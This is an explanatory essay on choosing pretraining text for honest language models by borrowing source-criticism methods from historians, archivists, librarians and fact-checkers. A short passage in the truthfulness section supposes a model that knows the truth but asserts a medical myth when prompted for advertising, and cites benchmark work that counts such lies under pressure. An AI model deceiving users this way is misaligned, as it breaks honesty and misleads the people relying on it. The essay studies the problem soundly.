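# Judging which sources to trust when choosing pretraining text for honest language models

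## How training text is chosen and why its sources might matter for honesty

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. It acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when developers expose it to trillions of words of existing text, including web pages, academic papers, encyclopedias and computer code. Developers choose the documents in this collection, called the corpus, mainly by how much they improve a model's measured abilities. Historians, archivists, librarians and fact-checkers also judge documents on other grounds, most importantly who is responsible for them. Their tests might help a developer who wants a model that tells the truth. Whether they do depends on how a model learns from text, how developers choose that text now, and what it means to call a model honest.

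### Learning by prediction

A model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a document it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. For a document of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, training reduces the sum

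L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The better the predictions, the smaller the sum.

The formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that the statements in pretraining text also carry no "true/false" labels. Suppose a hundred documents contain a sentence that begins "Cracking your knuckles", and seventy of them go on to say that it causes arthritis while thirty say that it is harmless. The model that minimizes L on those sentences gives the first continuation a probability of 70% and the second 30%, even if the thirty are medical textbooks, provided that nothing earlier in the documents tells the two groups apart. If something does, such as a publisher's name at the top, the model can learn one set of probabilities for textbooks and another for everything else.

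Pretraining produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers then post-train this model by training it further on selected examples, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. The choice of pretraining text is therefore one of several influences on the finished model's answers.

### Where the text comes from

Most developers draw at least part of their training text from the same web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive, collects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Common Crawl's monthly snapshots as partial samples of the web, which a program gathers by working outward from a list of starting addresses. The samples are far from random. They favour wikis, news sites, blogs and other platforms where users post, and they lean heavily towards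 English. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

Other collections supplement the crawl. The Allen Institute for AI published its whole training corpus along with its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76.1% of the tokens came from Common Crawl web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code and 2.6% from mathematical web pages. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Few developers of the most advanced models disclose as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have found transparency limited and inconsistent on several subjects, including training data, though it notes that trade secrets sometimes make this necessary.

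### From crawl to corpus

A typical pipeline extracts text from the raw crawl, applies rules about language and repetition, removes duplicates, filters for quality and finally mixes the data. The web portion of the Olmo 3 corpus shows how much each step removes.

| Step | What the developers did | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
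| Extraction | Stripped out page code and kept the text | 252.6 billion |
| Rules | Removed spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Kept one copy of each identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Kept one copy from each group of almost identical texts | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Cut boilerplate that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
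| Quality and topic scores | Sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers | 9.7 billion |
| Mixing | Drew on topics and tiers in chosen proportions | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty was kept for training. Some of the selection choices affect what anyone could later learn about a page's origin. For example, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-duplicates, and that copy may not be the original. They also note that removing duplicates discards the number of copies, which is a weak sign of quality.

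The quality score comes from a classifier, a small program trained on examples to separate text the developers want from text they don't. To choose the mix, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend of topics and collections, and measured how well each predicted the text of a set of test tasks. They then calculated which blend should do best overall. The resulting blend used only about two thirds of the tokens in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection but repeated the collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times. A source's reliability affected its share of the blend only to the extent that it improved the test results.

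The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer pipeline, from the company Reflection AI, that follows the same outline in a different order. The company starts with 245 billion raw pages and removes exact duplicates, leaving 97 billion. It then separates mathematics, code and science from the rest before applying any rules, because the standard rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical web text it ended up using. Ordinary English pages shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after the removal of near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after the rules and 6.7 trillion after the quality classifier.

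The Olmo 3 web pipeline doesn't identify a page's author or check its claims, and its blocklist of web addresses targets spam and adult content. Developers consider origin at the level of whole collections, when they decide which ones to gather. For example, the crawler that fetched the academic PDFs started from academic sites and paper repositories.

### Three ways to treat a doubtful document

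A developer who has reason to distrust a document can drop it, sample it less often, or keep it with a label that shows where it came from.

The simplest method is to score every document and drop those that fall below a threshold. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, a developer selecting 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion would keep the top-scoring quarter. Dropping a document also removes any true statements it contains.

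With sampling, developers choose how many times a model trains on each document, rather than only whether to include it. Let q be a document's place in the quality ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let f(q) be the number of times the model trains on documents at that place. A topic with N tokens then contributes N∫f(q)dq tokens to training. One of the curves in the Olmo 3 paper sets f to zero for the bottom 40% of documents and raises it to seven for the top 5%, so the model still sees a page in the middle, but far less often than the best pages. The rate can also fall below one. Reflection AI had 1.67 trillion tokens of web text in languages other than English and trained on 1.19 trillion, an average of 0.71 passes. Both developers rank documents by quality, but the same calculation would work if documents were ranked by how trustworthy their sources are.

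A source label keeps a document in the training set and adds information about it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put a short line of plain text before every training document, giving its type (book, paper, code or web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they trained the model to predict both this line and the document. After that, they kept the line but trained the model to predict only the document. Researchers call this technique metadata conditioning and have used it mainly to make training faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the web address is the label with the most consistent evidence of a speed-up. A label could also state how reliable a document is, and a developer could then ask the finished model to write as if its text carried the label for reliable documents.

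### Truthfulness, accuracy and honesty

In everyday speech "honest" and "truthful" are near synonyms. For language models the difference matters, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set it out with three definitions. In their strictest form, for any statement S:

- A model is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A model is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.
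- A model is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.

Later work usually uses the term "accurate" instead of "undeluded". Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy all come in degrees. A model that is both honest and accurate must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But neither honesty nor accuracy implies the other.

Two models might both tell a user that cracking the knuckles causes arthritis, a common medical myth. The first gives this answer however the question is phrased. It represents the myth as true and repeats it sincerely, so it is honest but inaccurate, and its answer is untruthful. The second answers correctly when asked neutrally but asserts the myth as fact when asked to write an advertisement for a hand clinic, so it is accurate on this point but dishonest. A test that scores only the statement cannot distinguish the two models,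 because the statement is equally false in both cases.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. As a working definition, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They count it as a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without looking inside the model. They also worried that a rule against dishonesty alone would favour models that come to believe whatever falsehoods are advantageous to assert.

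*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. It counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so even "No comment" is truthful. The test therefore scores separately whether an answer is informative.

The same paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a failure to learn. When they asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training on the same text should fix that error. But GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and that error may come from the text itself, since people often write this. A model that learned its text more faithfully would be more likely to repeat the claim. The largest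 models they tested in 2021 were generally the least truthful, though Ren and colleagues report that even larger models have since reversed the trend. GPT-3 also gave the knuckle-cracking answer, which would be an imitative falsehood for the sincere model in the example above.

### The proposal to weight text by reliability

If models imitate their corpus, one remedy is to give them a better one. Evans and colleagues, most of them then at the University of Oxford, proposed this in *Truthful AI* (2021). They argued that predicting human text was unlikely to produce a truthful system without changes, however large the model, though they called this argument speculative. They considered careful prompts and further training on small datasets, but described changing the corpus as a "more substantive (and costly)" remedy and listed three ways to do it. Developers could write new texts and filter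 old ones, giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists and less to unreliable material. They could include texts annotated to show how truthful the content is. Or they could add material that ties statements to the world, such as maps, sensor readings and databases.

Evans and colleagues ran no experiments on any of this. They expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web, which would make web text harder to filter for factual accuracy. They also doubted that training on human text, even carefully chosen text, would be enough to keep a model truthful on unfamiliar subjects or under hostile questioning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cites their paper when it lists training on appropriate data among the ways to make models more truthful.

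### The argument in six premises

We need a few more terms to connect that proposal to the methods of historians and librarians. The source of a document is whoever or whatever is responsible for it, such as an author, a publisher or a website. Its provenance is the record of where it came from, who made it, when, and how it was passed on. A source is trustworthy on a given subject to the extent that we have reason to believe something because the source asserts it. A medical journal may be highly trustworthy on arthritis but no more trustworthy than a newspaper on contract law.

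1. A model's answers reflect what the documents in its corpus assert.
2. A document's origin is evidence about whether its assertions are true.
3. Developers can assess that evidence for billions of pages.
4. Acting on it makes models more truthful at an acceptable cost.
5. A model that learns from more truthful sources is also more honest.
6. Someone may rightly decide which sources count as trustworthy.

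If all six premises hold, developers who want honest models should choose text partly by how trustworthy its sources are. Without the premise about honesty, the argument still supports choosing text this way to make models more truthful, which is the only benefit Evans and colleagues claimed for it. Unlike the others, the premise about who may decide concerns authority, and no training experiment could settle it. Evans and colleagues feared that political interests might capture whatever body judges truth for AI systems.

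The scale of billions of pages puts a practical limit on any method taken from libraries or archives. A librarian who spent one minute on each of the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl would need about 335 working years.

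## How historians test a source

Historians can rarely observe the events they write about, so they depend on documents whose authors may have been mistaken or lying. They decide what to believe by a procedure called source criticism. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, the French medievalist Marc Bloch credits its essential rules to a generation of scholars born around 1630, who wanted to know whether royal charters, saints' lives and the books of the Bible were what they appeared to be.

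Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, divided the testing of a source into two stages. External criticism establishes where a document came from and whether its text is intact. Internal criticism examines the document's statements to judge whether the author could know the facts, was willing to tell them and got them right. Utrecht University's *Source Criticism*, a current guide for history students, keeps the same division. If a document's origin is evidence about whether its assertions are true, this method should show which facts about origin matter and how much.

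### External criticism

Historians first ask who wrote a document, where and when. Langlois and Seignobos call a document "good for nothing" if none of these can be determined. A name on the title page is only presumptive evidence of authorship, usually strong for modern documents and often weak for ancient ones. To test it, historians compare the document's handwriting, vocabulary and standard formulas with those of documents whose origin is certain. For example, a poem that survives in an eleventh-century manuscript cannot be the work of Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221. Historians also look for mentions of the document elsewhere. If nobody quoted a supposedly early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who saw it then was a known fraud, it is probably modern.

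Forgers can adapt to these checks. Bloch tells how the nineteenth-century mathematician Michel Chasles presented letters in which Blaise Pascal appeared to have discovered universal gravitation before Newton. A critic objected that the letters used astronomical measurements made years after Pascal's death. Vrain-Lucas, who had forged the letters, promptly produced more, in which Galileo gave Pascal the measurements. The critic then noticed that Galileo complained of tired eyes in a letter dated 1641, although he had been blind since 1637. Another letter soon appeared, stating that Galileo had only just lost his sight. Forgeries often come in clusters like this, each seeming to confirm the others.

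Honest copying can also make one witness look like several. Langlois and Seignobos imagine twenty manuscripts of a lost text, of which eighteen have one reading and two have another. If seventeen of those eighteen were copied from the other one, the majority reading has only one witness. Shared mistakes are evidence of copying, because independent copyists are unlikely to make the same errors in the same places. Likewise, three chroniclers who describe an event alike count as one witness if two of them copied the third. In Bloch's example, two genuine accounts of Waterloo should agree that Napoleon lost, but if they agree in every detail, at least one author was copying.

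### Internal criticism

An authentic document can still be false, because its author may have lied or been mistaken. This is the distinction drawn earlier between a dishonest model and an inaccurate one. Langlois and Seignobos give historians a list of questions for each possibility, but they add that someone who only wants the facts need not care which it was.

The questions about good faith concern motives. The author may want a practical advantage, favour one group over another, be vain, hope to please the public or want to improve the story. Official rules can also force a clerk to record an irregular proceeding as a regular one. The questions about accuracy concern how well the author could observe and record events. Prejudice may have distorted what he saw, he may have stood in the wrong place or written years later, or he may have filled in details that didn't interest him. Some facts,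 such as the number of deaths in a battle, are more than one person could observe.

Most statements in most documents are also second-hand. Even a general describing a battle he commanded is largely repeating what his officers told him, so the historian has to judge the reliability of the informants too. Word of mouth makes this harder, because a story can change at each retelling. In a passage from their 2001 textbook, quoted in Vridar's *How Historians Work* (2012), Howell and Prevenier trust oral sources only as far as other kinds of evidence, such as archaeology, confirm them.

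Closeness to an event is therefore valuable in a source but not sufficient. The French officer Marbot wrote in his memoirs that he crossed the flooded Danube by boat on the night of 7 May 1809 and seized Austrian prisoners on the far bank. But Bloch compares the story with the armies' orders and marching records, which place those Austrian troops on the near bank. Napoleon's letters show that the flood had not yet begun, and Marbot didn't mention the exploit when he applied for promotion that June. Two other writers do report it, but one was a friend who had probably heard it from Marbot, and the other copied the friend. The staff officers' routine records are more credible, because the officers were also close to events and had no reason to invent the position of an Austrian corps.

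Tone is a poor guide to whether a source is truthful. Langlois and Seignobos point out that a habitual liar may sound more convinced than a hesitant person telling the truth, and that abundant detail may show only a lively imagination. They are more willing to believe a statement that damages its author's interests, or one that the original readers could easily have checked, though both signs must be used with care. For example, Charles IX of France accepted responsibility for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. This looks like a damaging admission, but they considered it a false boast.

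### Trusting claims rather than documents

Once these checks are complete, Langlois and Seignobos say, historians should judge each statement in a document separately, rather than sort authors into trustworthy and suspect and believe everything the first group wrote. Any statement may be false even if those around it are true. In a record of a sale, for example, the historian should examine the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price one at a time. The historian then rates each statement as worthless, suspect, probable or of unknown value. Even a probable statement remains only probable until independent observers agree on it.

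Bloch argues that a witness's reliability depends on what the witness was paying attention to. A doctor who has just examined a patient can describe the patient's appearance well but the furniture in the room poorly. He concludes that testimony can be good or bad, but no witness is good in an absolute sense.

An author's record of accuracy best supports new claims that resemble the old ones in subject and in what the author stands to gain. Bowdoin College's *Writing Guides* suggest that a pattern of verifiably true statements tends to make an author's other statements more believable. They also describe a soldier whose memoir gives an accurate account of his campaigns, as other records confirm, but leaves out his part in atrocities. His accuracy about troop movements gives little reason to trust him about the atrocities, the subject on which he has most to hide.

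A quality filter with a single threshold divides documents in the way Langlois and Seignobos warned against, and it would still do so if it scored trust instead of quality.

### Using a forgery as evidence

Historians can still learn from a document after they identify it as a forgery. The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the emperor Constantine, who died in 337, appears to give the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued from its language that it could not date from Constantine's time. For example, it lists "satraps", a title for Persian governors, among the dignitaries of Rome. Historians now generally date it to the eighth or ninth century. Though worthless as evidence of what Constantine granted, it is good evidence of the powers its forger wanted the pope to have and of what the forger thought an imperial grant should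 look like.

Bloch's general rule is that a lie is, in its own way, testimony. His example is a charter that Charlemagne supposedly gave to the church at Aix-la-Chapelle. Historians who prove it false avoid an error, but they gain knowledge only when they trace it to the circle of the twelfth-century emperor Frederick Barbarossa and to his imperial ambitions. Forgeries can even be accurate, since some forgers were replacing genuine documents that had been lost.

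Sincere errors are useful in the same way. In 1917 Bloch's regiment captured a German reservist, a merchant from Bremen. Behind the lines, the story turned into a rumour that he was a spy who had kept a shop before the war in Braisne, a small French town nearby. The rumour was false, but it shows how ready French soldiers were to believe in German spies.

This gives developers a reason to keep some false documents. A model that has never seen a rumour or a forged decree will be worse at explaining what people believed and why. But the benefit depends on knowing the document is false, and even experts can miss that. As the London Review of Books' *The Force of the Anomaly* points out, Bloch's account of the fall of France three times cites Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler without questioning them.

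### What a training pipeline would need

Utrecht University's guide tells students that most historians will seldom need external criticism, which means checking a source's origin and authenticity. Archivists and editors have often done that work for them. Nobody has done it for a web crawl, so developers who wanted to apply the historian's questions to one would have to find the answers themselves.

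| Question | What the pipeline would need | What a crawl supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | An author or publisher, and some check that the name is genuine | The web address, and a name on some pages |
| When did they write it? | The date of writing and of any later changes | The date of the crawl, and a date on some pages |
| Did they copy it? | The other versions, and the order in which people made them | Whichever other versions the crawler collected |
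| Could the author know? | The author's expertise, and how they learned each fact | Whatever the page happens to mention |
| Did the author have a motive to mislead? | The interests of the author and publisher on each subject | Sometimes the publisher's identity |
| What is each claim about? | The page divided into claims, with a subject for each | Undivided text |

The crawl date, like the handwriting of a medieval manuscript, shows that the text existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier someone wrote it. OsloMet's *Theoretical Foundations of Digital Source Criticism*, a handbook page for journalists, adds that people can alter online material after publication, so a page with a reliable name and an old date may contain newer text. Some publishers record the author and date in the page's code rather than in its visible text. A pipeline that keeps only the text, as the Olmo 3 developers'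 does, loses that information unless it stores it separately.

Pipelines come closest to the historian's method when they group near-duplicates, much as an editor groups manuscripts into families. But the editor draws a family tree to find out which version to trust, whereas the Olmo 3 developers kept the latest crawled copy. That isn't necessarily a bad choice. Langlois and Seignobos note that a sixteenth-century copy of a good manuscript can be better than a careless one from the twelfth. Choosing by date alone, however, would be a mistake. Software that looks for almost identical text will also miss a copyist who rephrases. It might have missed a schoolboy Bloch knew, whose teacher caught him copying his neighbour's essay even though he had turned every sentence round and changed active verbs to passive ones.

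The hardest requirement is to judge each claim separately. The Olmo 3 topic labels cover whole pages, so they cannot separate a doctor's remarks about a patient from those about the furniture. Langlois and Seignobos expected a historian to apply their list of questions more than a hundred times to each page of a document, until the habit became unconscious. At only a hundred judgements per document, the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication would require 970 billion judgements. Only software could make that many, but it would lack most of the facts about authors and their motives that the judgements depend on.

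### The case of the army communiqué

Suppose an army announces that its troops captured a town on 4 May, killing 900 of the enemy and losing 40 of their own. The army is an interested party, and Langlois and Seignobos put most official documents among those whose authors have a practical reason to deceive. Some of the announcement's claims are still much better evidence than others.

The name of the town and the date are probably right. The inhabitants and both armies know them, so a false statement would soon be discovered, and the army would usually gain little from it. Even an author who means to deceive has to surround the false parts with what Langlois and Seignobos call "a framework of truth". The figure of 900 enemy dead is less reliable because the army wants the number to be high, few outsiders can check it, and writers who report battle deaths commonly guess. Bloch mentions a king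 of Assyria whose count of enemy dead grows from one inscription to the next. The army has a reason to understate its own 40 dead but none to exaggerate them, so that figure is more credible as a minimum than as a total.

The date can also be wrong. Langlois and Seignobos warn that nearly every official report of proceedings misstates some small point of day, hour, place or attendance, because the rules require a tidy record. Bloch admits that he once backdated his signature on an official report because he was ordered to. An army might also move a victory by a day to match an anniversary. Calling a source "reliable on dates" is therefore a presumption that other evidence can overturn.

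A filter that drops the communiqué for its bias loses the date and the town, perhaps from the only surviving account, along with evidence of what the army wanted people to believe. Keeping it without identifying its source is also a mistake, because training will make the model more likely to repeat the figure of 900 as well as the date. If fifty newspapers reword the announcement, deduplication may leave all fifty versions in the corpus, and the figure will seem to have fifty independent sources. Sampling the communiqué less often doesn't help either, because it weakens the true and the doubtful claims equally.

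Langlois and Seignobos say that when a fact rests on one person's word, the historian should report only that this person, such as Thucydides or Caesar, states it. "The army reported 900 enemy dead" is true whatever the real number was. A model could learn to attribute the figure in this way instead of stating it as fact, but only if the army's name stays with the figure, either in the text or in a label attached to the document.

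### Questions that come after training

Bloch insists that documents are informative only to someone who knows what questions to bring to them. Prehistoric flints lay in the gravels of the Somme long before the nineteenth-century antiquarian Boucher de Perthes asked what they were. Bloch also estimates that at least three quarters of early medieval saints' lives contain no solid information about the saints, yet they are invaluable to anyone studying how people lived and thought when they were written. The same text can therefore be a bad source for one question and an excellent one for another. If a developer gives it a single trust score in advance, the score cannot reflect this difference.

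One reply is that a language model also gets questions, from its users. It could in principle treat the communiqué as good evidence for the date, poor evidence for the casualties and excellent evidence for how the army presented the war. Developers also know that users will ask about subjects such as medicine and history, so they can anticipate many of the questions and judge sources with those subjects in mind.

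But people ask a model questions after training, when the choice of documents is already fixed. A historian with a new question can go back to the archive and reread the communiqué. A model can do something similar if it has a search tool and the document is still online. Otherwise it has only what it learned in training, and it cannot discount the figure of 900 as the army's own unless it learned that the figure came from the army.

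## How librarians, archivists and fact-checkers judge what to keep and believe

Librarians, archivists and fact-checkers would each treat the army's announcement differently. A town library might never buy a volume of army communiqués, because few of its readers would open it. A national archive would keep the original as a record of what the army did, even if every figure in it were false. A fact-checker would advise readers to accept the date but doubt the claim of 900 enemy dead. A library chooses what to hold, an archive decides what to preserve, and a fact-checker advises readers what to believe, so a document can pass one test and fail another. Even librarians have confused these tasks, and a developer who borrows their criteria could do the same.

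### Selection and censorship in libraries

No library can hold every book, so librarians have to reject some. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the American library scholar Lester Asheim asks how this differs from censorship, since the reader goes without the book either way. He admits that lack of money and space is only part of the answer, because librarians would refuse some books even if money were no problem. He also admits that librarians and censors apply much the same standards. Both consider the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. These judgements are subjective. For example, readers tend to find an author more sincere when they agree with him.

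Asheim distinguishes selection from censorship by how people apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. Hardly any book is flawless, so the censor's approach can destroy much that is worth saving. The selector judges the whole work by its contents, while the censor may reject it over a single passage or the author's politics or religion. The selector also trusts readers to make up their own minds. Pinnell-Stevens applies the distinction to the internet in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* and calls Asheim's article the definitive statement on the subject for over 50 years.

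By this standard, the word filter used to build C4 looks more like censorship than selection. C4 is a popular corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and its developers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) cites a later investigation which found that the list did a poor job of removing harmful language but removed a disproportionate share of pages that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American or Hispanic-aligned English. Asheim had complained of censors for whom "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". The Olmo 3 sampling curves are closer to his idea of selection because they rank whole documents and give the best ones more weight, although they too discard the bottom 40%.

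### Appraisal and provenance in archives

Archivists assess which records are worth preserving, a process they call appraisal. Desai and colleagues argue that developers do something very similar when they filter web pages, and that a pretraining corpus is therefore an informal archive.

| | Traditional archive | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Documents and artefacts | Text |
| What people know about origins | Archivists record provenance and write guides for users | Often little, because of the scale and a lack of attention to provenance |
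| Sensitive material | Private papers, human remains, colonial collections | Private information, copyrighted text, text that demeans social groups |
| Where its authority comes from | Official status, use by historians, links with universities or museums | Academic papers, the developers' reputation, use in training models |
| Effect on knowledge | Shapes how people understand the past | Shapes later corpora and how developers reuse data |

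Both kinds of choice can have lasting effects. A corpus may contain the only surviving copy of a web page that its owner has since changed or deleted. Other developers reuse corpora for purposes their creators never intended. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus, a collection of books, to train a model that compared sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, an early language model, and other developers followed. The original researchers no longer distribute the collection, but copies remain available. Omissions last too, as archivists realised when historians came to write about marginalised groups and found how little material on them earlier generations had kept.

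Archivists, however, choose their criteria according to how people will use the archive, whereas developers mostly want better performance on a set of tasks. Neither purpose requires the documents to be true. Archivists can preserve a forged charter or a hateful colonial report without vouching for it. Desai and colleagues describe how archivists consult experts and members of the affected groups about offensive material, and sometimes annotate it rather than remove it. Such annotation is much like keeping a doubtful document in a corpus with a source label.

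Desai and colleagues want developers to document what they exclude and why, to build tools for searching corpora, and to let communities help set the criteria. Archivists can reply that a more basic practice is missing. In archival theory, provenance means recording where each item came from and also keeping all of one creator's records together, apart from everyone else's and in the creator's own order, because each record is easier to authenticate and interpret beside the others. It is hard to tell from the army's announcement how anyone arrived at the figure of 900, but the file it came from might also hold the field reports and an earlier draft with a lower number.

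A pretraining pipeline breaks up such files, because it keeps only some of a website's pages and mixes them with pages from millions of other sites. According to Desai and colleagues, most pretraining corpora contain little or no metadata about context or provenance. Developers therefore decide what to keep, as archivists do, but lack the record of origins that lets people use an archive as evidence.

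### A checklist made for choosing books

The best-known advice to readers in American universities is the CRAAP test, which the librarian Sarah Blakeslee introduced in *The CRAAP Test* (2004). Its name stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Meriam Library's *Evaluating Information* (2010), a handout from Blakeslee's university, California State University, Chico, lists 25 questions under these headings, including the following:

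- Currency: When did the information appear, and does the topic need recent information or will older sources do?
- Relevance: Does it answer the reader's question, at the right level?
- Authority: Who is the author, publisher or sponsor, and what qualifies them to write on this topic?
- Accuracy: What evidence supports it, and can the reader verify it in another source?
- Purpose: Does it aim to inform, teach, sell, entertain or persuade?

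Hapgood's *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), a post on the blog of the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, traces such criteria to librarians choosing materials on a limited budget. In 1978 a network of medical librarians met health professionals to decide how to choose health publications. Their criteria included accuracy, currency, point of view and scope of coverage. In the 1990s librarians used similar lists to choose websites for their collections, and then taught them to students as a way to decide what to believe online.

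The change of task matters because a reader who lands on an unfamiliar web page cannot assume that its publisher is what it appears to be, while a librarian comparing two medical encyclopedias usually can. Caulfield's example is a fact-check from the Russian state-backed broadcaster RT that accuses a critic of the Kremlin of serious errors. It is recent, relevant and well written, it cites many sources, and its stated purpose is to check facts.

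Caulfield also describes a small experiment from 1998, in which Ann Scholz-Crane asked students to evaluate two flawed websites. One organisation's site carried a press release about its own research, and only 7 of 25 students noticed that the organisation had produced the release. Scholz-Crane found no sign that any student had looked outside the document for information about its author, though all four librarians who did the same exercise had. Some students were given a list of criteria, but those without it applied much the same ones, so the list seems to have added little.

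The test still spread. Tardiff (2022), in *Have a CCOW*, says it appeals partly because it is simple enough for a librarian to teach in a single session. Ziv and Bene, in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, examined the online guides of 50 leading American universities in 2019 and 2020 and found checklist advice at 48 of them.

### How fact-checkers read a website

Fact-checkers work differently. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people think aloud as they judged live websites. The group included ten historians with doctorates and university posts, ten professional fact-checkers, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. All could leave a site and search the rest of the web at any time.

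In one task they compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to design anti-bullying programmes around particular groups, although studies show that gay and transgender students are more likely to be bullied. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and scored two points for describing the organisation specifically and correctly, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

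Another task used an article on minimumwage.com that argued that raising wages to follow the Danish model would increase food prices and eliminate jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsors "nonpartisan" research. Neither the site nor the institute discloses that both were created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not found the institute by then got a hint and three more minutes. Scores ranged from zero, for judging the site by its appearance, to four, for identifying the firm.

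Finally, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teachers' job protection. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. To get full marks, participants had to confirm this with at least one well-established source and one other.

| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
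| Score on the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score on the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score on minimumwage.com before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Participants who identified Berman | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
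| Time to identify Berman, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Score on the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Five historians wouldn't choose between them, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. The students found Welch fastest, but often through partisan websites that they didn't check.

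The College's name, logo, .org address and scientific layout impressed the historians. Seven of the ten commented on its article's references. One trusted the article because a doctor had signed it and it cited experts, though she never left the page to check either. Four of the article's ten references were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group. Another historian tried to research minimumwage.com, but she typed its name as two words without quotation marks, and the search engine returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Historians learn to seek out primary sources, and in the lawsuit task a third historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court brief. It never mentioned Welch, and a newspaper would have served him better.

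These historians were experts in source criticism, but their difficulty is understandable because the tasks called for external criticism, which most historians seldom have to do themselves. Wineburg and McGrew point out that most historians still work with printed documents in archives.

### Why it helps to leave the page

Most of the historians and students read vertically, judging a page by what was on it. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the page almost at once and opening new browser tabs to find what others said about whoever was behind it. One spent eight seconds on the College's site before searching for its name. He read the Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper and advocacy reports, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. He then saw the significance of its phrase "no group should be singled out", which he said he would have missed if he hadn't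 looked up the source.

Lateral reading works because a website's owner controls the page but has much less control over what other people write about it. Ziv and Bene point out that the owner benefits from looking credible whether or not the site is. A simple calculation shows why this weakens the evidence on the page. For any sign that a reader might notice,

odds that the site is reliable, given the sign = odds before × P(sign | reliable) / P(sign | deceptive)

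Suppose 90% of reliable sites and 80% of deceptive ones list references. Finding a reference list then multiplies the odds that a site is reliable by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. As more deceptive sites add references, this ratio falls towards one and the list becomes worthless as evidence. Now suppose newspapers have described 30% of deceptive sites as industry fronts, and have wrongly described 1% of reliable sites that way. Finding such a report divides the odds by 30, while finding none multiplies them by only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. Lateral reading is therefore better at exposing a deceptive source than at clearing an obscure one that nobody has written about.

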